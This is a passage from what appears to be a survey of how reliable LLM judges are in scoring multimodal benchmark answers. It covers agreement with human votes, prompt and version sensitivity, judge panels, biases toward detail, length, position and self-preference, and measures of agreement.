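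The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For 23 of the pairings, the human votes showed a statistically clear winner. The table's third column gives the number of these pairings in which the judge also found a clear winner, and how often that winner was the voters' choice.

| Judge | Kendall's τ with the voters' ranking | Clear winners matching the voters' | Pairings not recovered with up to 100 verdicts |
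|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 22 of 23 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 7 of 14 | 16 |

Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Nine models form 36 pairs, so Haiku, with a τ of 0.89, reversed two of them, and Luna, with 0.17, reversed 15. Han and Kim had predicted a median τ above 0.8, but it was 0.67.

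The last column covers the 23 pairings in which the voters' winner had at least 60% of the votes. Han and Kim repeatedly drew samples of 25, 50 and 100 of the judge's verdicts. They counted a pairing as recovered if at least 95% of the samples at one of these sizes favoured the voters' winner. With either Haiku or Flash-Lite as the judge, 25 verdicts were enough to recover 22 of the pairings, while eight pairings needed 50 or more human votes.

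Collecting more verdicts didn't help the other judges match the voters, because those judges' preferences were nearly even or opposed to the voters'. Suppose voters prefer model A 60% of the time but a judge prefers it only 45% of the time. A majority of 25 verdicts will favour A in 31% of samples, and a majority of 100 in only 13%. The larger sample agrees with the voters less often because it estimates the judge's preference more accurately.

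The votes record which answers users liked in 2025, and those aren't always the more correct ones, so the larger Claude models' lower agreement with the votes doesn't mean they are worse judges. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, and its result may reflect that setting. Without Luna, the median τ rises to 0.78, still below the prediction. Han and Kim dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some results, for reasons they describe as logistical. Even so, pairwise judging doesn't guarantee a stable ranking.

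### Rewording the prompt

Changing the prompt can change a judge's behaviour, just as changing the model can. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, February 2026) tested seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. The paper uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate the hidden quality of each rated item from all the scores it received.

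The study's measure of prompt consistency builds on these estimates. For each prompt version, Choi and colleagues group the items by score, compute the variance of hidden quality within each group and average over the groups. With V for this average,

C_V = (standard deviation of V across prompt versions) / (mean of V across prompt versions).

If V has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.02, C_V is 0.1, the highest value the study accepts. A low C_V means that a given score covers a similar range of quality whichever version the judge is given. C_V is a ratio, not a number of points, so it doesn't show how much a new wording would change a benchmark total.

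On text tasks, C_V was mostly below 0.30 and sometimes below 0.10. On the visual task, it ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, so no judge met the threshold on any part of that task. Gemini 2.5 Flash's C_V was between 0.03 and 0.29 on all but one of the text criteria, but between 1.00 and 1.32 on the visual ones. Larger models were generally more robust on text but not on images.

The visual task was rating generated and edited images, not answering questions about images. It also used 11-point scales, while the text tasks used scales of two to five points. A longer scale leaves fewer items at each score, which makes V harder to estimate and could account for some of the difference. The result is a good reason to test the effect of prompt wording in visual question answering, but it doesn't measure that effect.

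*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, October 2026), a text-only study, tested larger changes to the judge's instructions. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared GPT-4.1 mini's answers to 500 prompts with o3-mini's, and the answers stayed the same when the instructions changed. A score above 50 means GPT-4.1 mini is ahead, and the "outcome" for a prompt is a win, a loss or a tie.

| Change to the evaluation | Size of score change | Prompts with a different outcome |
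|---|---|---|
| None, simply run again | about 1 point | 21.2% |
| Put accuracy first | 0.5 points | 26.9% |
| Give the verdict without reasoning | 4.1 points | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.2 points | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 4.0 points | 35.0% |

Each replacement judge was run only once, in May 2026, so those rows are less certain. The first row shows that much of the change in outcomes is judge noise. Asking for a verdict without reasoning had a much larger effect. It lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score from 53.5 to 49.4, which erased its lead, and raised ties from 18.5% to 43.5% of outcomes. That prompt also dropped several other instructions, such as checking for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the whole cause.

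Using Gemini as the judge changed many individual verdicts but hardly changed the score. The score is therefore stable enough to compare these two models, but the individual verdicts are not stable enough to use as training data. With a different pair of models, the score might have changed more.

### Where judges agree

Judges agreed far more closely in *Beyond Entity Recognition* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, November 2026), which introduced a benchmark of knowledge questions about images. GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B each compared the answers of 21 multimodal models with reference answers. The three judges were unanimous on 97% of the samples and ranked the models in the same order. Human experts agreed with the judges' majority vote in 99% of 900 cases.

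The reference answers averaged about three words, and exact matches counted as correct without going to a judge. If the 97% includes those matches, agreement on the answers that were judged was lower. The identical ranking is stronger evidence than the 97%. Disagreement on 3% of samples could still move one model's score by up to 3 points if all the disagreements went in the same direction, and several neighbouring models were less than a point apart.

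This fits the near-perfect agreement in *Faithful GRPO*, where the answers were also short and had references. In *PVFH-Bench*, the judges disagreed over partly correct answers, and one model produced more of these answers than others did.

Judges can also agree on longer answers. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four judges, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked models on legal tasks for magistrates. Their rankings had a concordance of 0.984, where 1 means identical. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of research agents, a DeepSeek judge and a Qwen judge each made 9,874 pass-or-fail decisions on the same work and agreed on 93% of them. In 648 of the 715 disagreements, Qwen passed work that DeepSeek failed, so most of the difference came from Qwen being more lenient. On a subset of 20 tasks, rankings from different judges were also very similar.

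A change of judge is also more likely to reverse a ranking when the methods' scores are close, since an interaction of two points can reverse a lead of one point but not a lead of ten. Agreement between judges varied by benchmark. Kendall's τ between Ayyagari's judges ranged from 0.42 to 0.87 on Arena-Hard and from 0.87 to 0.96 on AlpacaEval 2, which only three of the four judges completed. None of these studies varied answer length, references and the distance between methods one at a time, so their separate effects remain unclear. A change of judge is most likely to matter for a gain as small as one point on long free-text answers.

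### When a judge version disappears

Companies regularly withdraw old models, so researchers have to move to a newer judge, which may not be better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) compared neighbouring versions in two text-only series, Qwen3 models of four sizes and four successive releases of MiniMax M2.

Yang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares two judges on the same questions and counts only those that exactly one judge gets right. If the judges are equally accurate, each should be right on about half of these. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would arise by chance about once in 450 times. They ran 18 such tests and applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. Only the change from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B remained significant, on two datasets. On one of them, accuracy rose from 46.3%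 to 61.7%.

None of the MiniMax upgrades showed a reliable gain, but that doesn't make the versions interchangeable. Two judges can be equally accurate but make mistakes on different questions, and those mistakes could favour different methods. McNemar's test won't detect this if the number of questions only the first judge gets wrong is close to the number only the second gets wrong.

An upgrade can also reduce a judge's agreement with human scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version changes on essay scoring, and all five changed how strict the judge was. Agreement improved from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell from 4.5 to 4.6.

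In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (October 2026), Zhang and Yang tested how scores change with a new version of the judge model, using machine learning research proposals without images. Qwen 3.6 scored weak and strong proposals alike about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5 did. Gemma 4 was only slightly stricter than Gemma 3 on average, but it scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower and strong ones 0.43 higher. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific assessment of each one.

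Zhang and Yang recommend adjusting the scores if only the judge's strictness has changed, rescoring the old answers if their ranking has changed, and rejecting the new judge if it no longer separates good answers from bad. To tell which has happened, they propose a check of about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of examples. The check needs scores from both versions of the judge, so researchers should run it before the old version becomes unavailable.

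A comparison with a published result usually fills only two cells of the two-by-two table of methods and judges. Suppose a 2023 paper reports 30.0 for method A under one judge, and a new method B scores 33.0 under that judge's successor. The 3-point gap combines the difference between the methods, any difference in the judges' overall leniency, and any tendency of either judge to favor one method. These effects can't be separated using the two scores alone.

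Researchers can fix this by scoring A's original answers with the new judge. If nobody saved those answers, they can run A again, but this adds answer noise. Converting old scores to new ones with a formula works less well. For both Qwen and Gemma, a straight-line formula fitted to all the shared proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in score change across proposals. For Qwen, a formula fitted to 40 or more proposals corrected most of the average shift, but for Gemma it often failed to do so even with 80.

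Papers also need to record the exact prompt. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates an unannounced change in scoring policy by instructing the same judge model to penalise every error it notices. Readers could not detect that change from the model's name alone.

### What a panel of judges adds

If one judge is unusually hard on a method, averaging its scores with those of other judges should reduce the effect. How much depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. The number of independent judges that a panel of k is worth is

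n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)r],

where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r on 1,000 text items, each with labels from 100 people. The nine judges came from seven model families and had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of additional judges could raise the value above 2.6.

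Using models from different companies hardly helped, as the three most similar pairs of judges each combined models from two companies. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of items.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as the best single judge (71.8%). On a second dataset, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. But identifying the best judge requires human labels. The nine judges' average accuracy on the first dataset was 67.5%, so a researcher without labels would have done better with the panel than, on average, with a judge picked at random.

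Repeated votes from one judge add even less. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated samples from the Qwen3 judges on one dataset. By the formula above, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes. Their panels of different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent.

A second judge can still reveal a bad judge's errors. In Han and Kim's study, seven of Luna's 14 clear winners were wrong. When the study kept only those that Haiku also found, seven of the remaining eight were right, but 15 of the 23 pairings then had no conclusion. Agreement between Haiku and Flash-Lite was less informative, because they agreed on all 23 winners, including the one they both got wrong.

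A panel is therefore most useful when researchers can't tell which judge is best and the judges make different errors. It can't remove a preference that all its members share, such as one for detailed answers. Averaging can also hide disagreement between judges. For example, if the gap is +5 points under one judge and −3 under another, the average is a gain of one point. Papers that use a panel should also report the gap under each judge.

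## Systematic errors: judges that neglect the image and favour detail

A judge could score every answer correctly out of 100 and then add three points to any answer longer than 100 words. If methods A and B both deserve an average of 60, but A writes short answers and B writes long ones, A gets 60 and B gets 63. Ten more judge runs give the same averages, so there is no judge noise, but B's lead in every run comes only from the length bonus.

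### From a repeated gain to a real one

The argument that a gain must be real because it repeats has five steps:

1. Method B scored higher than method A in every judge run.
2. Judge noise alone would rarely produce such a consistent lead.
3. Therefore this judge gives B's answers higher scores on average.
4. The judge's average error is the same for both methods.
5. Therefore B's answers are better.

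Repeated runs can establish steps 1 to 3, but they provide no evidence for step 4, which usually goes unstated. Let q be the average score that a method's answers deserve, and e the judge's average error on them. The gap between the methods is then

(q_B − q_A) + (e_B − e_A).

More runs measure this sum more precisely without separating its two parts. The conclusion follows only if e_A and e_B are equal, meaning that the judge's errors are unrelated to the method. In the thought experiment, the difference in quality is 0 and the difference in error is 3. (A judge that squeezes its scores into a narrow part of the scale also errs systematically, but it mostly shrinks gaps instead of creating them.)

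Trying other judges only partly tests step 4, because they may all favour long answers. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) is a text-only study of AI agents working in teams. Its judge was supposed to count falsehoods that agents asserted, but it counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. This mismatch was correlated with the treatment under test, so it biased the comparison instead of just adding noise. Labels from three capable judges led to the same error when the researchers scored them in the original way.

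Such errors don't necessarily lower reliability statistics either, and a bias can even raise them. In the earlier intraclass correlation example, the variance between answers was 3.24 and the noise variance 0.81, which gave 0.80. Suppose the judge starts giving length bonuses unrelated to quality, which add 1.00 to the variance between answers. The correlation rises to 4.24 / (4.24 + 0.81) = 0.84, so the judge looks more reliable although its scores are worse.

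*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) found that KR-20, which measures how well the yes-or-no items of a marking scheme agree with one another, depended almost entirely on the answers being marked and was therefore of very little use for assessing the judge. In this text-only study, KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 for verdicts that contained no errors.

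Text-only studies have also found judges that are consistent but wrong. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, each judge was precise but erred in its own direction, so "replication sharpens a biased estimate". *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' stability under changes that should not matter with their response to real changes in quality. Highly stable judges scored 0.945 on stability but only 0.319 on responsiveness.

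### What happens when the image is missing

For questions about images, the most direct check on a judge is to take the image away. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (April 2026), Zou, Sridhar and colleagues showed judges pairs of answers and counted how often each judge picked the answer that people had preferred. They then repeated the test without the image and defined

image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without the image.

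On the benchmark *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4o's accuracy was 66.45% with the image and 65.46% without it, so its image reliance score was about 1 point. On VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,247 pairs chosen to be difficult, its score was 3.2 points (61.12% with the image and 57.92% without). Across six judges and both benchmarks, the score ranged from −1.0 to 4.0. LLaVA-1.6-34B was slightly more accurate on *MLLM-as-a-Judge* without the image. All six judges are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

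A low score doesn't prove that a judge ignores the image. The image might correct some verdicts and make about as many others wrong, or the text alone might reveal which answer people preferred. Newer judges do make some use of images. When Cai and colleagues gave 11 of their judges blank images in place of the real ones, the judges were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and test condition.

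Zou and colleagues identified the clue in the text as informativeness, by which they mean how much an answer offers beyond the bare minimum, such as reasons, background or examples. They had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. On 100 pairs from each benchmark, its choices matched human annotators' choices 91% and 94% of the time.

In about 68% of the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* pairs, people preferred the more informative answer, so detail was a helpful clue. In the other 32%, they preferred the less informative one, so the judge had to rely on correctness because detail was misleading. The informativeness bias is the judge's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second.

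| Judge | Accuracy where detail helps | Accuracy where detail misleads | Informativeness bias | Bias with answers of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 44.6 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 | 33.7 |

When the more informative answer was the wrong choice, all three judges were right less than half the time. Their overall accuracy hides this because the more informative answer is the right choice in about 68% of the benchmark's pairs. Always picking it, without using the image, would be slightly more accurate than GPT-4o. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, GPT-4o's accuracy would fall to about 56%.

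The last column shows the results of a test of whether the bias toward informative answers is just a bias toward longer ones. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair by repeating or padding its content, and told it to add no new information. They kept only the pairs whose lengths then differed by no more than a few words. GPT-4o's bias fell by about a quarter, so length explains part of the effect but not most of it. However, the padding may have made the shorter answers clumsier, which would have kept the measured bias too high.

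These figures rest on the assumption that people's choices are correct. Zou and colleagues reviewed the human labels and changed those they considered mistaken, but presentation can sway people too. In the text-only study by Chen and colleagues, models that read only the surface form of answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. If people and judges both overrate detail, comparing their choices will not reveal the shared error.

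### Judges that see correctly and still choose wrongly

A judge may pick the wrong answer because it misread the image, or because it read the image correctly but did not use that information. Zou and colleagues collected examples in which a judge answered the question correctly when asked directly, then preferred a more detailed answer that contradicted its own.

*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is by pairing correct answers with copies that changed visual details, such as a colour or a count, but left the reasoning intact. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to pick the correct answer in 30.5% of comparisons. This total includes 14.0% in which it also answered a direct question about the image wrongly and 16.4% in which it answered that question correctly. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, another small open judge, the figures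 were 23.5%, 9.4% and 14.1%. Both judges therefore made more than half of their errors on details they could identify when asked directly.

The untrained judges spotted the altered answers more than 80% of the time when the answers also contained faulty reasoning, but did much worse when only the visual detail was wrong. A judge can therefore do well on a test full of badly reasoned answers and still miss fluent answers that misdescribe the image. Training on such altered answers reduced Flex-Judge's error rate from 23.5% to 14.3%.

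Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question first and then use its own answer as a reference for judging, which should help if the judge can see the right answer. Overall accuracy fell by 1.4 points. It rose from 26.3% to 31.8% where detail misleads, but fell from 85.3% to 80.7% where detail helps, because the judge began rejecting true details that its own answer had left out.

Their proposed method, BIRCH, builds the reference from the answers under comparison:

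1. The judge corrects each answer against the image and removes claims that the image doesn't support. If an answer names a Boeing 747 but the image can't confirm the model, the corrected version says "a commercial airliner".
2. It merges the corrected answers into a single text, called the anchor.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

The anchor covers every detail in either answer, so the judge no longer penalises true details for being absent from the reference. With BIRCH, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%, with improvements on both kinds of pair. Across eight judges and both benchmarks, the gains ranged from 2.6 to 9.8 points and were largest for models that understand images well. In a timing test with one model, judging took about twice as long.

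BIRCH reduces the bias without removing it. With it, GPT-4o was still right only 45.3% of the time where detail misleads, and its informativeness bias was 44.8 points. The judge can also copy an error from an answer into the anchor. In one case, an answer gave 5.2 million instead of 5,200 million, and the judge failed to correct it.

### Nine controlled changes in MM-JudgeBias

A pairwise test shows which answer a judge prefers, but many benchmarks use pointwise scores. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 multimodal judges that score one answer at a time from 1 to 10 without a reference answer. The benchmark has 1,804 samples drawn from 29 existing datasets. Its questions about images are meant to be impossible to answer from the text or the image alone. For each sample, the judge scores the same answer before and after a change to the question or the image.

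Five of the nine changes remove or replace something the judge needs, so the score should fall. The other four leave the quality of the answer unaffected, so the score should stay where it was. Let y be the original score, ŷ the score after the change and S the top of the scale, here 10. For changes that should lower the score, the measure is

Bias-Deviation = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1), over samples with y > 1.

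If an answer drops from 9 to 5, it has lost 4 of the 8 points it could lose, so its value is 0.5. A score that stays the same or rises counts as 0. For changes that should make no difference, the measure is

Bias-Conformity = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, S − y).

Here an answer that moves from 9 to 8 gets 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. On both measures, higher is better and 1 is the maximum.

| Change | Score should | Mean over all judges |
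|---|---|---|
| Image replaced with a black one | fall | 0.287 |
| Question deleted | fall | 0.317 |
| Image and question both removed | fall | 0.547 |
| Question replaced with an unrelated one | fall | 0.976 |
| Image replaced with an unrelated one | fall | 0.516 |
| Description of the image added to the question | stay | 0.856 |
| Unrelated image added to a text-only task | stay | 0.905 |
| Image altered without changing its content | stay | 0.835 |
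| Text related to the question added to the image | stay | 0.874 |

The judges almost always detected when an answer didn't fit the question, which requires only the text. They were much less likely to detect a missing or wrong image. In one example, the question was about figures in a financial report, and the researchers replaced the report with a picture of elephants. Qwen3-VL-30B wrote that the image showed elephants and contained no financial data, but that this didn't affect the answer.

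Results differed widely between models. The table gives a selection, with Claude Opus 4.5 in its reasoning mode.

| Judge | Black image | Question deleted | Unrelated image | Average of all nine | Variance between runs | Variance between samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.278 | 0.955 | 0.869 | 0.6 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.680 | 0.589 | 0.959 | 0.858 | 0.2 | 5.3 |
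| o3 | 0.276 | 0.354 | 0.337 | 0.675 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.121 | 0.250 | 0.628 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.211 | 0.296 | 0.616 | 0.6 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.148 | 0.160 | 0.570 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.158 | 0.208 | 0.566 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

Lee and colleagues don't give a unit for the variances. The values are too large to be variances of Bias-Deviation or Bias-Conformity, which lie between 0 and 1, but they are consistent with squared points on the ten-point scale. If that is the unit, the mean variance between runs over all judges, 0.8, corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and the mean variance between samples, 6.1, corresponds to 2.5 points.

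LLaVA-Critic-72B, which was trained specifically for judging, resembles the judge in the thought experiment. Its scores hardly varied from run to run, yet when the image was black, an answer lost only about 15% of the points it could lose. Gemini 3 Pro's scores were less repeatable but fell far more when the image was missing. A researcher who chose between these two judges by repeatability alone would pick the one that neglects the image. General ability was not a reliable guide either, since GPT-5.1 and o3 scored well below Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that averaged 0.757 with reasoning.

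Judge noise also affects both measures, so extreme values need careful interpretation. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, two of them differ by about 1 point on average. For an answer that scored 9, this alone would lower Bias-Conformity to about 0.87, close to the averages in the last four rows of the earlier table. Noise may therefore explain much of the apparent sensitivity to harmless changes, but not all of it, because LLaVA-Critic-7B had almost no noise and still scored between 0.82 and 0.93. Noise also produces some accidental drops, which Bias-Deviation counts as correct reactions. GPT-4.1 mini's Bias-Deviation of 0.049 for a black image is about what noise would produce if the judge had not reacted to the missing image.

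### Can a judge fairly score an answer without the image?

A judge that must give a number for an answer about a missing image has no correct number to give, so a high score may reflect the lack of a way to decline. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on three judges, allowed them to reply "N/A", and excluded those replies from the measures.

GPT-5 mini declined to score 17% of the samples, Qwen3-VL-8B 26% and LLaVA-Critic-7B 7%. The overall averages fell slightly, from 0.612 to 0.595 for GPT-5 mini, from 0.660 to 0.607 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.647 to 0.605 for LLaVA-Critic-7B. Lee and colleagues conclude that their original test was fair.

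Their reply is convincing for the black image but not for every change. When the image was black, the three judges were allowed to decline but did so only 5% to 16% of the time, and the answers they scored lost 12% to 16% of the possible points. When both the image and the question were missing, GPT-5 mini declined 87% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B 96%. Forcing these two judges to give a score therefore understated their ability to detect that there was nothing to assess. When only the question was missing, each declined about half the time.

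Lee and colleagues also tried three changes to the prompt on the same judges. Explaining what each score from 1 to 10 means made little difference. Telling the judge to check the question, image and answer raised the overall average for GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL-8B but lowered it for LLaVA-Critic-7B. Requiring a structured inspection of each input worked best, raising the average from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini, from 0.660 to 0.726 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 0.647 to 0.653 for LLaVA-Critic-7B.

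The structured prompt improved GPT-5 mini's Bias-Deviation with a black image from 0.111 to 0.372, but lowered it with an unrelated question from 0.995 to 0.852 and made the judge less stable under harmless changes. A prompt that directs attention to the image can therefore introduce other errors, so researchers need to test it with their own judge.

### Position and verbosity

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, and it matters for pairwise verdicts. Suppose a judge picks the second of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A new method whose answers are always shown second then wins 60% of the comparisons without being better. Judging each pair in both orders brings its average win rate back to 50%, which makes position bias the easiest of these errors to remove.

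Verbosity bias is a preference for extra words that add no content. Lee and colleagues tested position bias and verbosity bias on 200 samples with five judges. For position, they swapped the two answers and checked whether the judge still preferred the same one. For verbosity, they added redundant sentences to an answer by hand and compared it with the original in both orders. The judges varied widely in their sensitivity to position, and verbosity affected them even more, with some strongly preferring the padded version.

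Swapping the order of the answers can't correct for a bias towards verbosity, because the longer answer is longer in either position. Asking the judge to ignore length addresses only part of the problem, since the informativeness bias largely persisted when Zou and colleagues equalised the lengths. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, that altering generated images can raise the scores judges give them.

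### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers. Lee and colleagues found that judges tended to give their own answers higher scores, but higher scores alone do not show overrating. As *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explains for text-only judges, a model may score its own answers higher because they are better. That study therefore compares the judge's scores for its own answers with a separate estimate of the scores they deserve.

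In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) separated preference from quality in another way. Twelve multimodal models each wrote captions for 4,500 images, and then all twelve scored all the captions, once with human-written references and once without. The researchers put the average scores in a table with a row for each caption writer and a column for each judge. They rescaled each column to the same mean and spread to remove differences in strictness, then did the same for each row to remove differences in caption quality. The rescaled scores show how highly each judge scored each writer compared with the other judges, after these adjustments.

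Every model scored its own captions higher than the judges did on average, with or without references. With references, the excess was 3.02 standard deviations for InternVL2.5-8B, 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.55 for GPT-4o. With only twelve judges, the highest possible value is a little over 3. These values measure generosity relative to the other judges, so a high value can reflect a small difference in actual scores. References lowered the excess for GPT-4o but raised it for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

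In one caption, Gemini 2.5 Pro described wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the image. Most judges scored the caption below their own average, but Gemini gave it full marks.

The preference extended to related models. Four models built on Qwen rated one another more generously than average in nine of twelve cases. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two of its successors, perhaps because they reused some of its components and training data. Combining five judges reduced the self-preference measure to 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone without references. The combination agreed with human ratings slightly better than GPT-4o did on one caption dataset and slightly worse on another.

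The study covers captions, not answers to questions, and its judges are fairly old. Its measure also can't detect a preference that all twelve judges share, because rescaling the rows removes it along with real quality. Still, the result is a reason not to evaluate a model with a judge from its own family, or with a judge whose outputs the model was trained on.

### How explanations raise scores

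Many new methods have a model write out its reasoning before or after the answer. Cai and colleagues tested how such text affects judges that see the image but have no reference answer. They kept each answer fixed and added an explanation supporting it. On average, the 14 judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation, 29.7% with an ordinary justification, and 28.6% with step-by-step reasoning. Deliberately persuasive arguments had no more effect than ordinary justifications.

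The judges also rejected fewer right answers, so the explanations seem to have made them more lenient without making them more discerning. Cai and colleagues checked this with two quantities from signal detection theory. Let w be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, r the share of right answers that it rejects, and z the function that converts a share into its position on a standard normal curve. Then

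d′ = z(w) − z(r) and c = [z(w) + z(r)] / 2.

The quantity d′ measures how well the judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and c measures how reluctant it is to accept any answer. Explanations lowered c by about 0.4 on average, while the change in d′ was too small to distinguish from zero.

This leniency can create a large false gain. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a new method adds step-by-step reasoning without changing any of them. At the average rates, the judges accept 76.7% of the right answers and 57.6% of the wrong ones without reasoning, or 67.2% overall. With reasoning, they accept 88.3% and 71.4%, or 79.9% overall. The method appears to gain almost 13 points, and it would appear to do so each time the evaluation was repeated.

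Acceptance rose because the explanations made a plausible case for the particular answer, not because they added text. Generic explanations made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from a different question made them much stricter. When the explanation and the answer formed a single response, as they usually do in free text, wrong answers gained 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the main test.

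Two recent judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected slightly more wrong answers when explanations came with them, although Luna became more lenient on a second dataset. Knowing the answer only partly protected the other judges. On easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations still reduced the share of wrong answers rejected from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to be conservative or to answer the question first increased rejection of wrong answers on average, but the effect of the conservative instruction ranged from a gain of 22.7 points for one judge to a loss of 1 point for another.

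### Which methods are most exposed to a false gain

These experiments altered answers and inputs under controlled conditions but didn't re-examine published gains, so any conclusion about a particular kind of method is an inference. The inference is strongest for methods that add visible reasoning, because Cai and colleagues changed the reasoning and kept the answers fixed. If the judge sees the reasoning and has no reference answer, a gain of several points may come from leniency alone.

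A judge's bias towards detail can also inflate the scores of methods that make answers longer or more detailed, especially in pairwise comparisons. Such methods could include training on detailed captions or prompting for a thorough answer. If the extra detail is correct and useful, the higher score is deserved, but a judge that neglects the image will also reward invented detail.

Retrieval methods, which look up documents and give them to the model, probably carry a similar risk. They add names, dates and background facts that make an answer more informative, and a judge often can't check these against the image. None of the experiments tested a retrieval method directly, so this case is the least certain.

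The same biases can hide a real improvement. A method that stops a model from inventing details often makes its answers shorter and more cautious, and a judge that favours detail may score them lower.

The risk should be smaller when the judge compares only the final answer with a short, clear reference, because explanations and extra facts then have less influence. Researchers can test a suspicious gain by removing the reasoning from both methods' answers and rescoring them, or by comparing the methods on answers of similar length. If they have human ratings for a sample of the answers, they can estimate the judge's error for each method and correct the scores.

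## How closely judge scores match human ratings

Researchers usually look for a judge's systematic errors by comparing its scores with human ratings. The apparent agreement depends on the measure used, because each measure misses some kinds of error.

### What each measure hides

In this invented example, people rate four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale. Judge 1 scores every answer one point higher than people do, and Judge 2 gives every answer a 3.

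| | People | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Answer B | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Answer C | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Answer D | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Exact agreement | | 0% | 25% |
| Agreement within one point | | 100% | 75% |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | undefined |
| Cohen's kappa | | −0.23 | 0.00 |

Judge 1 ranks every answer correctly but scores each one a point too high, so its exact agreement is zero. It would still measure the gap between two methods perfectly, because the extra point cancels when one method's score is subtracted from the other's. Judge 2 has higher exact agreement, but its scores don't depend on the answers, so it could never tell two methods apart. It still reaches 75% agreement within one point, because that standard is lenient on a short scale.

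Correlation measures how closely the judge's scores rise and fall with people's. It ignores constant errors and differences in scale. If the judge's scores changed by only 0.1 for each one-point change in people's scores, the correlation could still be 1, but a real gain of one point would look like a gain of 0.1.

Chance-corrected measures such as kappa subtract the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

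κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if both raters used each score as often as they do now but assigned the scores independently. For Judge 2, observed and chance agreement are both 25%, so kappa is 0. The correction for chance can be large. *Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) compared a Gemini judge with people on 1,499 judgments of generated text, images, audio and video. The two agreed 70.8% of the time, but Scott's pi, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.41, which implies chance agreement of about 50%.

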